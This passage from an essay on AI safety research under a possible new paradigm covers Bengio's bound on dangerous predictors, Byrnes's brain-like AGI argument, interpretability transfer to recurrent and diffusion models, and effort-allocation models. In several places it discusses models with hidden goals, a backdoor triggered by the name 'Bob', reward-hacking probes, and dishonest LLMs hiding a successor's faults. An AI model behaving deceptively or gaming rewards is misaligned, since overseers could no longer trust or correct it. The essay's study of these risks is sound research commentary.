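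The paper also proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Among untrained predictors with similar accuracy, let R be the largest share that are dangerous. Let C be the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The chance of a dangerous result is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million.

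Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is modest because training never rewards that pattern. The proof is short, so almost all the uncertainty lies in those two claims.

Critics can object that a capable predictor might develop hidden goals anyway. Training routinely produces networks that would almost never occur by chance, so the rarity of predictors with hidden goals doesn't rule them out. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by comparing predictors of similar accuracy. Training selects for accuracy, and they see no reason for it to favour the dangerous ones among equally accurate predictors. They also want the system to explain its answers through written statements whose probabilities it must keep consistent, though they concede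 that some of its beliefs might never appear in words. The argument is plausible, but accuracy and hidden goals could be linked in ways nobody expects. Researchers could begin testing for such a link by training small predictors this way and checking whether they underestimate harm in a coordinated pattern.

Even a perfect result would not cover honest mistakes, malicious users or agents that other people build around the predictor. The proof also assumes that the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. The paper describes what the labelling step has to achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

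LawZero now has the money to try. It started with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*), and in September 2026 it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). Its *Research* page lists conceptual papers and experiments on existing language models, including one in which models detected when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The Logic reports that the team's immediate aim is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to their current models. This is a sensible way to enter early, because the guardrail could be useful even if the industry never adopts a new architecture.

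### Byrnes's case for studying brain-like AI now

Byrnes's criticism of LeCun is part of a wider argument about AI that might learn as the human brain does. *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* describes the brain as combining large-scale learning, for instance in the cortex, with specific evolved reflexes. He thinks these reflexes supply the basic drives that shape what a person comes to want. Developers of a brain-like AI would have to write the equivalent of these reflexes themselves.

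LLMs get much of their behaviour from human text. Before any safety training, an LLM has learned from many descriptions of kindness, promises and guilt, and developers can draw on these when they ask it to behave well. A brain-like agent would get its motives from the reward its designers wrote, so it might understand kindness but have no inclination to be kind. On this view, reassuring results from LLMs could mislead researchers, because the good behaviour may depend on motives learned from human text, which a brain-like agent would lack.

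In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes acknowledges a good case for waiting. The technology doesn't exist yet, and it will be easier to study once researchers know more about it and have code to test. He still thinks a lot of the work has to start now, because nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. He compares building such a system before finding out to engineering a new intelligent species and only then asking whether it will care about people. He also believes researchers already know enough to begin, since the human brain shows that social drives are possible.

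Other researchers doubt that the next paradigm will look like this. Developers might instead add the missing abilities to an LLM, and the agent would keep much of what it learned from text. LLMs are also becoming more like the systems Byrnes expects, because developers now train them with a great deal of reinforcement learning. The flawed graders described earlier are badly designed rewards. Byrnes's central question, what to reward, would therefore matter even if his forecast about the architecture is wrong.

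Byrnes's case rests on neuroscience and argument, since nobody can run tests on a system that doesn't exist. But researchers could test one of its main steps now. They could give a small planning agent a learned score for helping a simulated person, then give it more and more time to search for plans. If the score kept rising while the person became worse off, researchers would have a working example of the failure Byrnes predicts, and a way to compare reward designs before anyone relied on them.

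## How much research on current systems carries over to a new paradigm?

Byrnes's warning that LLMs could give researchers false reassurance about a brain-like AI applies to other new paradigms too. Researchers who stay with current systems are betting that enough of their work will remain useful if developers change methods. They can learn on today's models and lose little by moving to the new paradigm late if most of that work carries over, but if hardly any does, they could be starting again just as an unfamiliar system becomes powerful.

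### Direct and indirect transfer

In direct transfer, researchers use a method on the new system itself, such as a behavioural test written for LLMs. In indirect transfer, the research makes LLMs more trustworthy, and people then use those LLMs to help build, test and monitor the new system. For example, a technique that trains an LLM to admit mistakes might not work at all on a planner with a world model, but an honest LLM could still help write the planner's tests and report which ones the planner failed.

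How well a method transfers directly depends on what it needs from the system.

| Kind of work | What the new system must have | What researchers would have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests and the software that runs them | Inputs and outputs that the test can handle | Some tasks, and the check that scores predict behaviour |
| Training experiments | A way to train it towards a chosen behaviour | The training runs and measurements |
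| Interpretability methods | Internal activity that researchers can record and change, arranged in a familiar way | Tools fitted to each model, and explanations tied to particular parts |
| Chain-of-thought methods | Readable reasoning that the system relies on | Possibly everything |

Behavioural tests carry over most easily because they don't depend on how the system works. To test whether an agent deletes files it should keep, researchers need some files and an agent that can act on them. Inspect could run the test on any system that can receive the task and send back an action. A robot controller that turns camera images into motor commands would need different tasks, but testers could still keep a hidden score separate from the visible reward, as the 2017 gridworlds did.

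Training experiments can be repeated on a new kind of system. In one, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other teams try to discover it. The results for an LLM might not hold for its successor, but a new team could reuse the question and the controls, and avoid known mistakes. The team could also train the new system in the UK institute's flawed coding environments and test whether learning to cheat there makes the system misbehave elsewhere.

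Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires more similarity between the old and new systems to carry over. One reason for optimism is that a general-purpose system needs only a small part of its knowledge for any given task, so researchers can look for the few active parts whatever the architecture.

Chain-of-thought methods carry over least, since a prompt that scores text for legibility is useless on a list of numbers. Some of the experimental designs might still work. For example, researchers could run hint tests on any system that explains itself, and measure how much better a monitor performs when given a planner's predicted states as well as its actions.

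### Interpretability tools on recurrent models

Interpretability research has already carried over to a new paradigm once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces probes, such as those that can flag reward hacking during training, back to work on image recognition. Researchers later used probes to detect whether a language model was processing a true statement. The method transferred easily, but some of these probes failed on negated statements, which suggested that they were detecting something that only correlated with truth.

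Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested whether three interpretability tools made for transformers would work on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. Unlike a transformer, which can look up any earlier token, a recurrent model compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. For two of the tools, the researchers also compared a Mamba model with a transformer of similar size trained on the same data.

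One tool steers a model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. The pattern is the average difference in activity between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in the matched transformer, and it had little or no effect on flattery or refusal in either. Another tool reads a model's provisional prediction of the next token from its middle layers. These predictions improved with depth in both recurrent designs, as they do in transformers.

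The third test is closest to a safety problem. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice, which the models answered truthfully, and then tested whether the probes could identify the right answers to hard questions that mentioned Bob. A score of 1 means that a probe always ranks a right answer above a wrong one, and guessing scores 0.5. A standard probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. A detector for unusual internal activity scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.79) than on the transformer (0.84).

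These tools worked largely because they rely on a running total that both transformers and the recurrent models have. Each layer adds its result to this total, which the next layer reads. A system without it would be a much harder test. Paulo and colleagues also left out circuit analysis, which traces how particular components work together.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, is more pessimistic about recurrent models and concludes that many existing techniques don't directly apply to them. Circuit analysis began with image networks, but the circuits researchers describe in transformers often involve attention, which purely recurrent models lack. Smaller changes in architecture can also cause problems. Many LLMs send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. If a researcher alters one layer to see its effect, later layers may send tokens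 to different experts, making it hard to tell which change produced the result.

### Newer tests on hybrid and diffusion models

Several open models now combine the two designs, with one attention layer for every few recurrent layers. Earlier research found that the attention layers were mainly responsible for retrieving facts from the prompt in such models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tested this by giving hybrid models a small dictionary, with entries such as "mango=wood", and asking for the value of one word.

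In one experiment, researchers used two prompts containing the same dictionary, one asking for the value of "banana" and the other for the value of "ginger". They copied the output of a single block of recurrent layers from the banana prompt into the model as it processed the ginger prompt. The model then gave banana's value in 97–99% of cases. Attention still looked up the answer, but the recurrent block determined which word it looked up. An overseer who inspected only the attention layers, because earlier work had located retrieval there, would have missed the recurrent block's role.

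The choice of test mattered too. The larger Qwen model still answered every question correctly after the researchers removed this block, because later layers made up for the loss. Removing the equivalent block from a small Granite model reduced its accuracy to zero. Someone who had tested only removal, and only on the larger model, could easily have dismissed the block as unimportant.

The mechanism carried over surprisingly well. Qwen and Granite use different recurrent designs, and their developers trained them independently. Yet when Zeng and colleagues replaced Granite's block with Qwen's, without changing either model's weights, accuracy recovered to 92–94%. The task was artificial, with eight dictionary entries and one-token answers, so the result may not extend to more complicated behaviour. Still, it suggests that methods for testing cause and effect can remain useful when explanations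 of how a particular architecture works no longer apply.

Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds, differ more from ordinary LLMs. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a short list of active features, many of which people can name. The researchers faced choices that don't arise with an ordinary LLM, such as whether to collect activity from masked or visible tokens, and whether to steer every token in each round or only those still masked.

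With those changes, the method worked. The researchers scored steering by how strongly the intended concept appeared and how fluent the text remained. The diffusion model Dream scored higher than a matched LLM at five of the six layers they compared. At the deepest layer, Dream scored 0.38 and the LLM scored −0.02. Dream may benefit partly because the steering is applied again in each of 30 rounds.

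A standard check on an autoencoder is to replace a layer's activity with the autoencoder's version and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. In LLMs, the replacement usually makes predictions worse, but in early layers of the diffusion models, it sometimes made them better. Researchers who brought the check over from LLMs would need to work out what counts as a good score in diffusion models.

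Some claims of transfer are much weaker than they look. Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reported that 99.98% of the features in a small Mamba model strongly matched a feature in a small transformer. They scored each match by dividing the number of tokens on which both features were active by the number on which at least one was, and counted scores above 0.35 as strong. The best match scored only 0.41. At that score, two features that are each active on 100 tokens are active together on about 58.

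The researchers also chose the threshold after seeing the scores and picked the best match among 32,768 candidates for each Mamba feature. They didn't measure how well unrelated features would match, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement is due to chance.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the idea that all capable networks come to represent the world in much the same way. If it is true, researchers could translate a new system's internal activity into concepts they already know from LLMs. The hypothesis is one of the main reasons to expect interpretability to transfer, but researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports it.

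Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations aren't more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks still tended to have the same items as close neighbours. For instance, two networks might both place "wolf" near "dog" without having the same overall arrangement of concepts.

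Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction could have removed a real trend, because it adjusts the best score found across many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question.

Even a high similarity score may not help an overseer much. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. It split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Tools that read what a model has taken from its input may therefore transfer better than tools that explain what it does next. An overseer usually wants to know both what an agent has recognised and what it will do, since an agent can recognise a chance to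 cheat without taking it.

But Usama and Chang also found that untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 on average, while trained networks scored 0.612. Much of the similarity may come from the architecture, which was largely the same across the models they compared. If so, the similarity is little evidence that findings would carry over to a system with a different architecture.

### A test can run and still mislead

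Findings about generalisation, or how training on some examples affects a system's behaviour on others, are the least likely to carry over directly. A new system might generalise differently from an LLM even with the same training and tests.

The reversal curse is a well-studied example. An ordinary LLM that has learned "A is B" often can't answer the reverse question, because its training rewards predicting B after A but not A after B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain why diffusion models suffer less from it. Diffusion training can hide A and ask the model to recover it from B, which strengthens a stored link from B to A. In a simplified one-layer model, B's contribution to predicting A is

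attention paid to B × strength of the stored link from B to A

Reversing the sentence changes the attention weights but not the strength of the link. Suppose training raises that strength from 1 to 5, and B's attention weight is 0.6 in the original order and 0.3 in reverse. B's contribution, the product of the two, rises from 0.6 to 3 in the original order and from 0.3 to 1.5 in reverse, even though training never included the reverse order.

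The advantage is only partial. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion model on statements of the form "A's parent is B". The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 47% of the time and "Whose parent is B?" only 25%. It also scored just 24% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the first question but uses unfamiliar words, so some of the failure comes from the wording rather than from having to reverse the relationship.

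This could matter for a safety test. Suppose a company's documents always name a secret project before the project's client. Testers might find that an LLM trained on these documents can't name the project when asked about the client, and conclude that the question is safe. A diffusion model trained on the same documents might name the project more often, and testers would miss this if they relied on the LLM result instead of rerunning the question.

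Good behaviour can also have different causes in different systems. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models whose training had improved their answers to reversed questions. They found little evidence that the models stored a single fact usable in either direction. The results fitted better with the models storing a separate entry for each direction. Two systems can therefore get the same score on a test but behave differently on cases it leaves out.

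Results vary widely even among LLMs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated a well-known experiment in which training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions. They found the effect again in GPT-4o, but consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. Stopping training early usually prevented the effect while preserving most of the skill the model was learning.

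Researchers already have to repeat experiments on new models, and a change of paradigm would make this more important. Results from a small version of the new system might not hold for a large one, and a single training run could miss or exaggerate an effect.

A harder problem is that a test may stop measuring what it used to. Suppose a short test for flattery flags 80% of the LLMs that flatter users in long conversations and 10% of those that don't. If half of all models flatter, a flagged model has an 89% chance of being a flatterer. Now suppose that for a new kind of system, the test flags 40% of the flatterers and 30% of the rest. If half of these systems flatter too, a flagged one has only a 57% chance of being a flatterer, compared with 50% before testing. The software would still produce a score, but researchers couldn't detect the change from the score alone.

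Researchers can look for this problem by comparing test scores with behaviour in longer, more realistic tasks. They would need several versions of the new system, some that flatter and some that don't. They could train these deliberately, although flattery trained into a system might differ from flattery that arose by accident. Behavioural tests are the easiest work to carry over to a new paradigm, but they still need this check before anyone relies on them.

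### The case that little will survive

Sceptics have argued since at least 2018 that safety researchers rely too heavily on the present paradigm. One analogy is New York in the 1890s, which had more than 100,000 horses and a serious manure problem. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove the manure, but cars made that problem irrelevant and brought exhaust fumes instead. Some dangers remained, such as collisions with pedestrians, but methods for stopping a runaway horse didn't help with a car. On this view, researchers should bet on present safety work only as far as they are confident that the paradigm will last.

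The sceptics of 2018 thought that many basic features of machine learning might disappear within decades, including the separation of training from use, reinforcement learning, and learning by small adjustments to a network's weights. Eight years later, developers still rely on all three. That is too short a time to refute a forecast about decades, but it shows that AI products can change enormously while many of the basic features of machine learning stay the same.

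Some of the safety work from that period carried over, and some did not. Frontier developers turned out not to need Safety Gym. Learning from human preferences carried over from Atari games to chatbots. It requires only two attempts that a person can compare, so it never depended on the agent playing games. These are only two cases, but both suggest asking what a method assumes before asking how well it works today.

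Another argument is that while a field's hard central problem remains unsolved, solutions to minor problems may fit only the current approach. Most of them become useless when someone finds an approach that solves the central problem. For example, an engineer who perfects the gears of a surgical robot has wasted the effort if surgeons need a different range of movement.

Defenders of research on current systems answer that many fields advance mainly through small contributions that combine well. Better data, better training algorithms and faster code all improve an AI model, and people can work on each separately. Even Mamba kept many components of earlier designs. The sceptics reply that deep learning had already solved the central problem of making AI capable before these improvements, leaving only smaller problems. The defenders point out that many experts didn't recognise this at the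 time, which makes it hard to know whether the central problem of alignment has also been solved already.

The experiments on recurrent and diffusion models support the defenders on methods for measuring or inspecting a system. Small advances in probes and autoencoders carried over to new designs, often with modest changes. The sceptics have a stronger case on methods for giving a system good motives. Researchers have not agreed on how to do that for a very capable AI, and Byrnes's objection applies to any method that relies on what an LLM learned from human text. None of the transfer experiments tested a method of this kind.

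### Using LLMs to study their successors

Work on current systems that doesn't transfer directly could still be useful indirectly. If LLM assistants can rerun old experiments on a new system with little human effort, researchers can recover findings without repeating years of work. An LLM can also read a new agent's messages and actions and flag anything suspicious. Petri already uses one model to test another, and Xiaomi uses agents to find flaws in training environments. Neither use requires the two systems to share an architecture.

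Developers could also use LLMs to design the new system, to generate its training data, or as one of its components. A dishonest LLM in any of these roles could pass on its own faults or hide those of the new system. Work on LLM honesty would then affect the new system's safety even if its techniques applied only to LLMs.

Even an LLM that doesn't scheme against its users can do poor research. Nobody can fully check whether a safety method will work on a system that doesn't yet exist, so an assistant could produce a convincing report that is wrong. Sceptics argue that people can recognise such a report only if they understand for themselves what will carry over to the new paradigm. One answer is to judge an assistant by its honesty and judgement on problems that people can check. That is sensible, but it assumes that the assistant's care will generalise to problems they can't check.

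Better assistants also help the people building the new system. If LLMs speed up the invention of a successor as much as they speed up safety research, safety researchers may not gain any time to study it. Indirect transfer is therefore most valuable when researchers get early access to the new system and can use LLMs to test it while developers are still changing it.

Researchers can also make direct transfer more likely while still working on current systems. Some hybrid and diffusion models already have downloadable weights, so someone developing a probe or a behavioural test for LLMs could try it on one of each before publishing. A failure would show which assumptions the method depends on while it is still easy to change.

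## How should effort be divided when the next paradigm is uncertain?

Trying an existing probe on a hybrid model may take a researcher a few days, but moving a career or a grant programme to a new kind of system is a much larger commitment. The right number of people to move depends on how likely a new paradigm is and how valuable a year of work would be with and without one. Nobody knows these quantities precisely, but simple arithmetic shows which matter most.

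### Forecasting from age alone

Astral Codex Ten puts the chance of an advance as big as the LLM within three years at 25%. The estimate rests on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used a similar rule. He assumed that an observer has no reason to think they are seeing something at a special moment in its life, so the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

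Suppose a method is t₀ years old. It will be superseded within the next t years only if its present age is more than t₀/(t₀ + t) of its whole life. The chance of that is 1 − t₀/(t₀ + t), which simplifies to

t/(t₀ + t)

The transformer dates from 2017, so it was nine years old in 2026. Its chance of being superseded within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. The same rule gives very different answers for smaller and larger advances:

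| Latest advance of this size | Age in 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 60% | 71% |
| Transformer and LLM (2017) | 9 years | 25% | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 16% | 24% |

Two people could therefore disagree about whether a new paradigm is likely only because they have different rows in mind.

Even for one row, the rule is inexact because Lindy's law can be defined in more than one way. In the essay, "nine more years" is a median, so the LLM has an even chance of lasting longer. But *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about signals from alien technology, defines the law by the average remaining life. If that average is nine years, the LLM has a (9/12)² chance of surviving another three, or 56%. The chance of a successor within three years is then 44% rather than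 25%.

The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objected that Gott's rule ignores everything else people know about the thing. A follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), explained that the rule is right for someone who knows that a thing exists but not how old it is. Once they know its age, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. If major AI methods lasted between 10 and 15 years, with every length equally likely, a nine-year-old method would have a 40% chance of being replaced within three years. If they lasted between 20 and 40 years, it would have no chance of being replaced in that time. The history of AI is too short to settle how long major methods usually last, since the gaps between the landmarks on Astral Codex Ten's list range from two years to more than forty.

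The next advance could come sooner or later than the rule predicts. Astral Codex Ten expects it sooner, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI systems will increasingly do research themselves. But AI systems' research may also prolong the present paradigm. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished progress by steady improvement from progress that needs a rare creative idea. If AI systems mostly speed up steady improvement, LLMs will get better faster and developers will have less reason to replace them.

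Astral Codex Ten also argues that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. The essay predicts that if that improvement stops, companies will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have. A successor might then go from a neglected idea to a frontier model very quickly, leaving little time to influence its defaults.

A reasonable starting guess is a one in four chance of a paradigm change as large as the LLM within three years, though half or twice that would also be reasonable.

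### What researchers expected

Surveys don't narrow the range much, and the best-known ones are out of date. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 researchers, 76% of whom thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, according to TechSpot. Two-thirds of the respondents worked in academia, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question was about scaling, so someone who expected an LLM with one important addition could have given the same answer as someone who expected a completely different system.

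*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on 17 interviews conducted with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the LLMs of the time, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, recalled that many people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough. Ryan Greenblatt thought models would probably need a deeper recurrent architecture to reason without words. He said this more than two years before the reports about Astra, which shows that a researcher can sometimes name a plausible next step without knowing when it will come.

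Two of the seven thought safety researchers should concentrate on the current paradigm regardless of how likely it was to last, because they can study LLMs now but can't study a system that doesn't exist yet. This is a good reason not to run experiments on a hypothetical architecture, but it doesn't apply to looped models, diffusion models or small world models, which researchers can already download.

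### When should one researcher move?

A single researcher deciding how to use one year can compare the average value of early work on the new paradigm with that of work on current systems. Let p be the chance that the new paradigm arrives. If it does, a year of early work on it is worth s. If it doesn't, a year of work on current systems is worth c. Let τ be the share of c that transfers to the new paradigm.

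Early work is worth ps on average, because it pays off only if the paradigm arrives. Current work is worth c with probability 1 − p and τc with probability p, which comes to c(1 − p + pτ). Early work is the better choice when

p > c/(s + c(1 − τ))

This example sets c to 1 and assumes that half the value of current work transfers. If early work would be worth four times as much as current work, the researcher should move when the new paradigm has more than a 22% chance of arriving. If it would be worth twice as much, the threshold is 40%. These inputs are illustrative, since no one has measured them, but the formula shows how much each one affects the threshold.

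Transfer has a fairly small effect on the threshold. With s at 4, the threshold is 20% if nothing transfers and 25% if everything does. Halving s changes it much more. A funder who wants a better answer should therefore spend more time studying what early work could achieve than how much of today's research will survive.

The value of s already includes the chance of failure. Suppose a year of early work would be worth 20 if it led developers to adopt a safer default, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of success is one in five, s is 4. If the work also has a one-in-ten chance of entrenching a bad default that does as much harm as the good one would prevent, s falls to 2. The histories of RLHF and Safety Gym don't justify great confidence in estimates of either chance.

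p should be the chance that the particular candidate a researcher picks will succeed, whereas the 25% forecast covers any successor as large as the LLM. If one candidate accounted for the whole 25%, s would have to be above 3.5 for early work to be the better choice. If four candidates were equally likely, each would have a chance of about 6%, and s would have to be above 14. Early work on a single speculative architecture therefore needs an exceptional payoff, unless its results would also help with some of the other candidates.

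The formula assumes that early work is worth nothing if the paradigm fails. That is too harsh for some projects. A researcher who builds a test for planning agents might find that it also works on LLM agents, and LawZero's guardrail is meant for existing models. If early work is worth f when the paradigm fails, the threshold becomes

p > (c − f)/(s − f + c(1 − τ))

If f is half the value of current work, the threshold falls from 22% to 12.5% when s is 4, and from 40% to 25% when s is 2. Choosing a project that is useful whether or not the paradigm succeeds can help as much as finding a more likely paradigm.

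Researchers' own work might also change p. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that someone who thinks LLMs are unusually easy to align should consider making them more capable, so that they reach superintelligence before a more dangerous design does. In its example, a person who can change whatever they work on by 10% lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point through LLM safety research, and by almost 3 points more through capabilities research.

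The argument is valid on those assumptions, but few people could shift an industry's direction by that much. Acting on it also leaves little room for error, because helping LLMs get there first may bring the danger forward, and does harm if LLMs turn out not to be the safer design. Safety researchers who enter a new paradigm run the same risk, since a good training environment or a well-publicised test could help it succeed.

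### Why a field should split

Researchers who share the same estimates and follow the threshold would all make the same choice, staying at 21% and moving at 23%. That would be a strange way to divide a field's effort, because the hundredth researcher on a problem usually adds less than the first.

A common way to represent this is to assume logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. If x is the share of effort that goes into early work, the total value is

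ps × ln(x) + c(1 − p + pτ) × ln(1 − x)

At the best split, moving one more researcher in either direction gains nothing. This happens when ps/x equals c(1 − p + pτ)/(1 − x), which gives an early share of

ps/(ps + c(1 − p + pτ))

With p at 20%, s at 4, c at 1 and τ at 0.5, the early share is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or 47%. The earlier rule for a single researcher would have put nobody on the new paradigm, because 20% is below its 22% threshold. The table uses the same values of c and τ.

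| Chance that the paradigm arrives | Early share if s = 4 | Early share if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 17% |
| 20% | 47% | 31% |
| 40% | 67% | 50% |

These shares describe the whole field, so an individual choosing what to work on should look at what others are already doing. If 5 out of 100 researchers worked on the new paradigm and the right number was 47, the next person to join them would add about 17 times as much as the next person to work on LLMs. Most people could then ignore small changes in the forecast and go where they were most needed, given their skills.

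But the percentages depend heavily on the assumption about returns. Logarithmic returns make the first few researchers very valuable, whereas a real team may need several people and a lot of computing power before it achieves anything. If value instead grew with the square root of effort, the early share at p = 20% would be 44% for s = 4, but only 16% for s = 2. The model gives good reason to have some people on each side, but much weaker reason to put nearly half of them on early work.

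### Which work gains from waiting?

The division of effort also has to change over time. Ord's 2014 essay on when to work on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) begins with a reason for delay that he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years working on a distant danger may discover that they chose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

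Ord set four considerations against this. Correcting a field's course does more good the earlier it happens. Skills and influence are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. Recruiting others can multiply the work available later, and he thought an hour spent building a movement early might yield a hundred hours of work. Some research has to go through stages that can't overlap, although he was least sure how much that mattered. He concluded that people should put more of their early effort into direction, skills and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later.

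The case for starting early is stronger for some work on a new AI paradigm than for other work. Persuading environment suppliers to adopt a common audit benefits from an early start because it is a way to correct the field's course. A detailed study of how one experimental architecture stores facts is much more exposed to nearsightedness. But Ord allowed for some early research if it helped to show which risks were credible or attracted other researchers, and a small study of a new architecture could do both.

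Ord's timetable is now out of date. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, which left at least 25 years for growth to produce results. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he gave a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He put the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thought the people already working on AI risk probably did too little slow work, such as founding a research field or training students.

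Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave an additional reason to do specific research early. If a danger comes soon, few people will have had time to work on it, so each of them matters more. If it comes late, many more will have contributed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared preparing for AI within 20 years with preparing for AI 20 to 70 years away. He also assumed logarithmic returns, because nobody knew how hard either problem was. The value of work on the early scenario relative to the later one was then the product of three ratios:

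- how likely the early scenario was compared with the later one, which his colleagues put at 0.22 (the median estimate)
- how well researchers could already see what would help in each case, at 1.5 in favour of the early scenario
- how much work the later problem would receive in total compared with the early one, at 10

The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though the early scenario was much less likely. A second model assumed that work attracts more work, and it made the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable. The inputs were guesses by five to eight people, and the first model's result ranges from 0.12 with everyone's lowest guesses to 153 with their highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither scenario was worth vastly more than the other, and that people might be neglecting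 the early one.

The third ratio is the most useful for choosing between paradigms, because it counts all the work a problem will receive before anyone needs the answer. If developers took ten years to adopt world models, hundreds of safety researchers could join the area first, and today's pioneers would be a small part of the total, even though the area may look neglected now. If a company switched to world models within months of LLM progress stalling, the handful of people who already understood them would do most of the early safety work. Early entry is therefore most valuable for paradigms that could arrive suddenly, but forecasters are also least able to predict when those will arrive.

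The same reasoning favours research on LLMs in one respect. If very powerful AI comes within the next few years, developers are more likely to have built it from LLMs than from a method they have barely tested. Research on current systems hedges against that outcome and can't be postponed.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later modelling paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also argued that funders should probably be spending more now. One of its example funders was the FTX Foundation, whose parent company collapsed in November 2022. The collapse shows that money saved until funders know more may not be available later.

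### Waiting with a few scouts

Funders can pay a small group to follow the new paradigm while everyone else continues their current work, then move more people if it begins to succeed. This is like an option in finance, a right to decide later that has value because it lets the holder avoid some mistakes.

Suppose there are ten researchers, with p at 20%, s at 4, c at 1 and τ at 0.5. If they all work on current systems, they produce 9 units of value on average. If they all move early, they produce 8. Now suppose one of them scouts and produces nothing else, while the other nine delay their decision until the scout reports. If the paradigm fails, the nine produce 9 units. If it succeeds and its defaults are still open, they move and produce 36. If the defaults have already settled, they stay put and produce 4.5, because only half their work transfers. Let w be the chance that the defaults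 are still open when the scout reports. The average is then

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (36w + 4.5(1 − w)) = 8.1 + 6.3w

If there is a 50% chance that the defaults are still open, scouting yields about 11.3 units on average, more than either alternative. It beats staying put as long as w is above about 14%. The 68% chance in the earlier example from Arthur's model would raise the average to 12.4.

The calculation overstates the value of scouting because it assumes that the scout is always right and that nine people can change fields at once. If waiting lowers the chance that defaults are still open, each 10-percentage-point drop reduces the group's expected output by 0.63 units, or about 7% of what the whole group would have produced by staying put.

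Researchers scouting new paradigms will report too late if they wait for certainty. *Broad Timelines* makes this point about transformative AI as a whole, arguing that uncertainty about when it will arrive will probably last until it is happening, when only blunt and hurried responses remain. Funders could instead agree in advance on what would make them act. For instance, they might double the scouting group when a new design matches an LLM trained with the same amount of computing power, and move a whole team when a frontier developer begins a large training run with it.

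The second of those signals is hard for an outsider to see. A scout who read every paper would have known about looping well before September 2026, but would not have known that OpenAI had reportedly chosen it for Astra. Scouts need contacts inside companies, or access to information like the six-month plans that developers outline for the EU's AI Office. They also need to have tests ready to offer. A group that has already adapted its tests to small open models can give a developer results within weeks, whereas one that has only written forecasts would still have to build the tests.

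### Two groups that placed different bets

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000, when few people expected neural networks to dominate AI. Because its researchers couldn't know how a powerful system would be built, their 2014 technical agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, concentrated on problems they expected to arise with any highly capable agent. One was how a reasoner should judge the odds of a mathematical claim it has no time to prove, such as whether a distant digit of pi is a 7. Another was how to design an agent that would let people correct it.

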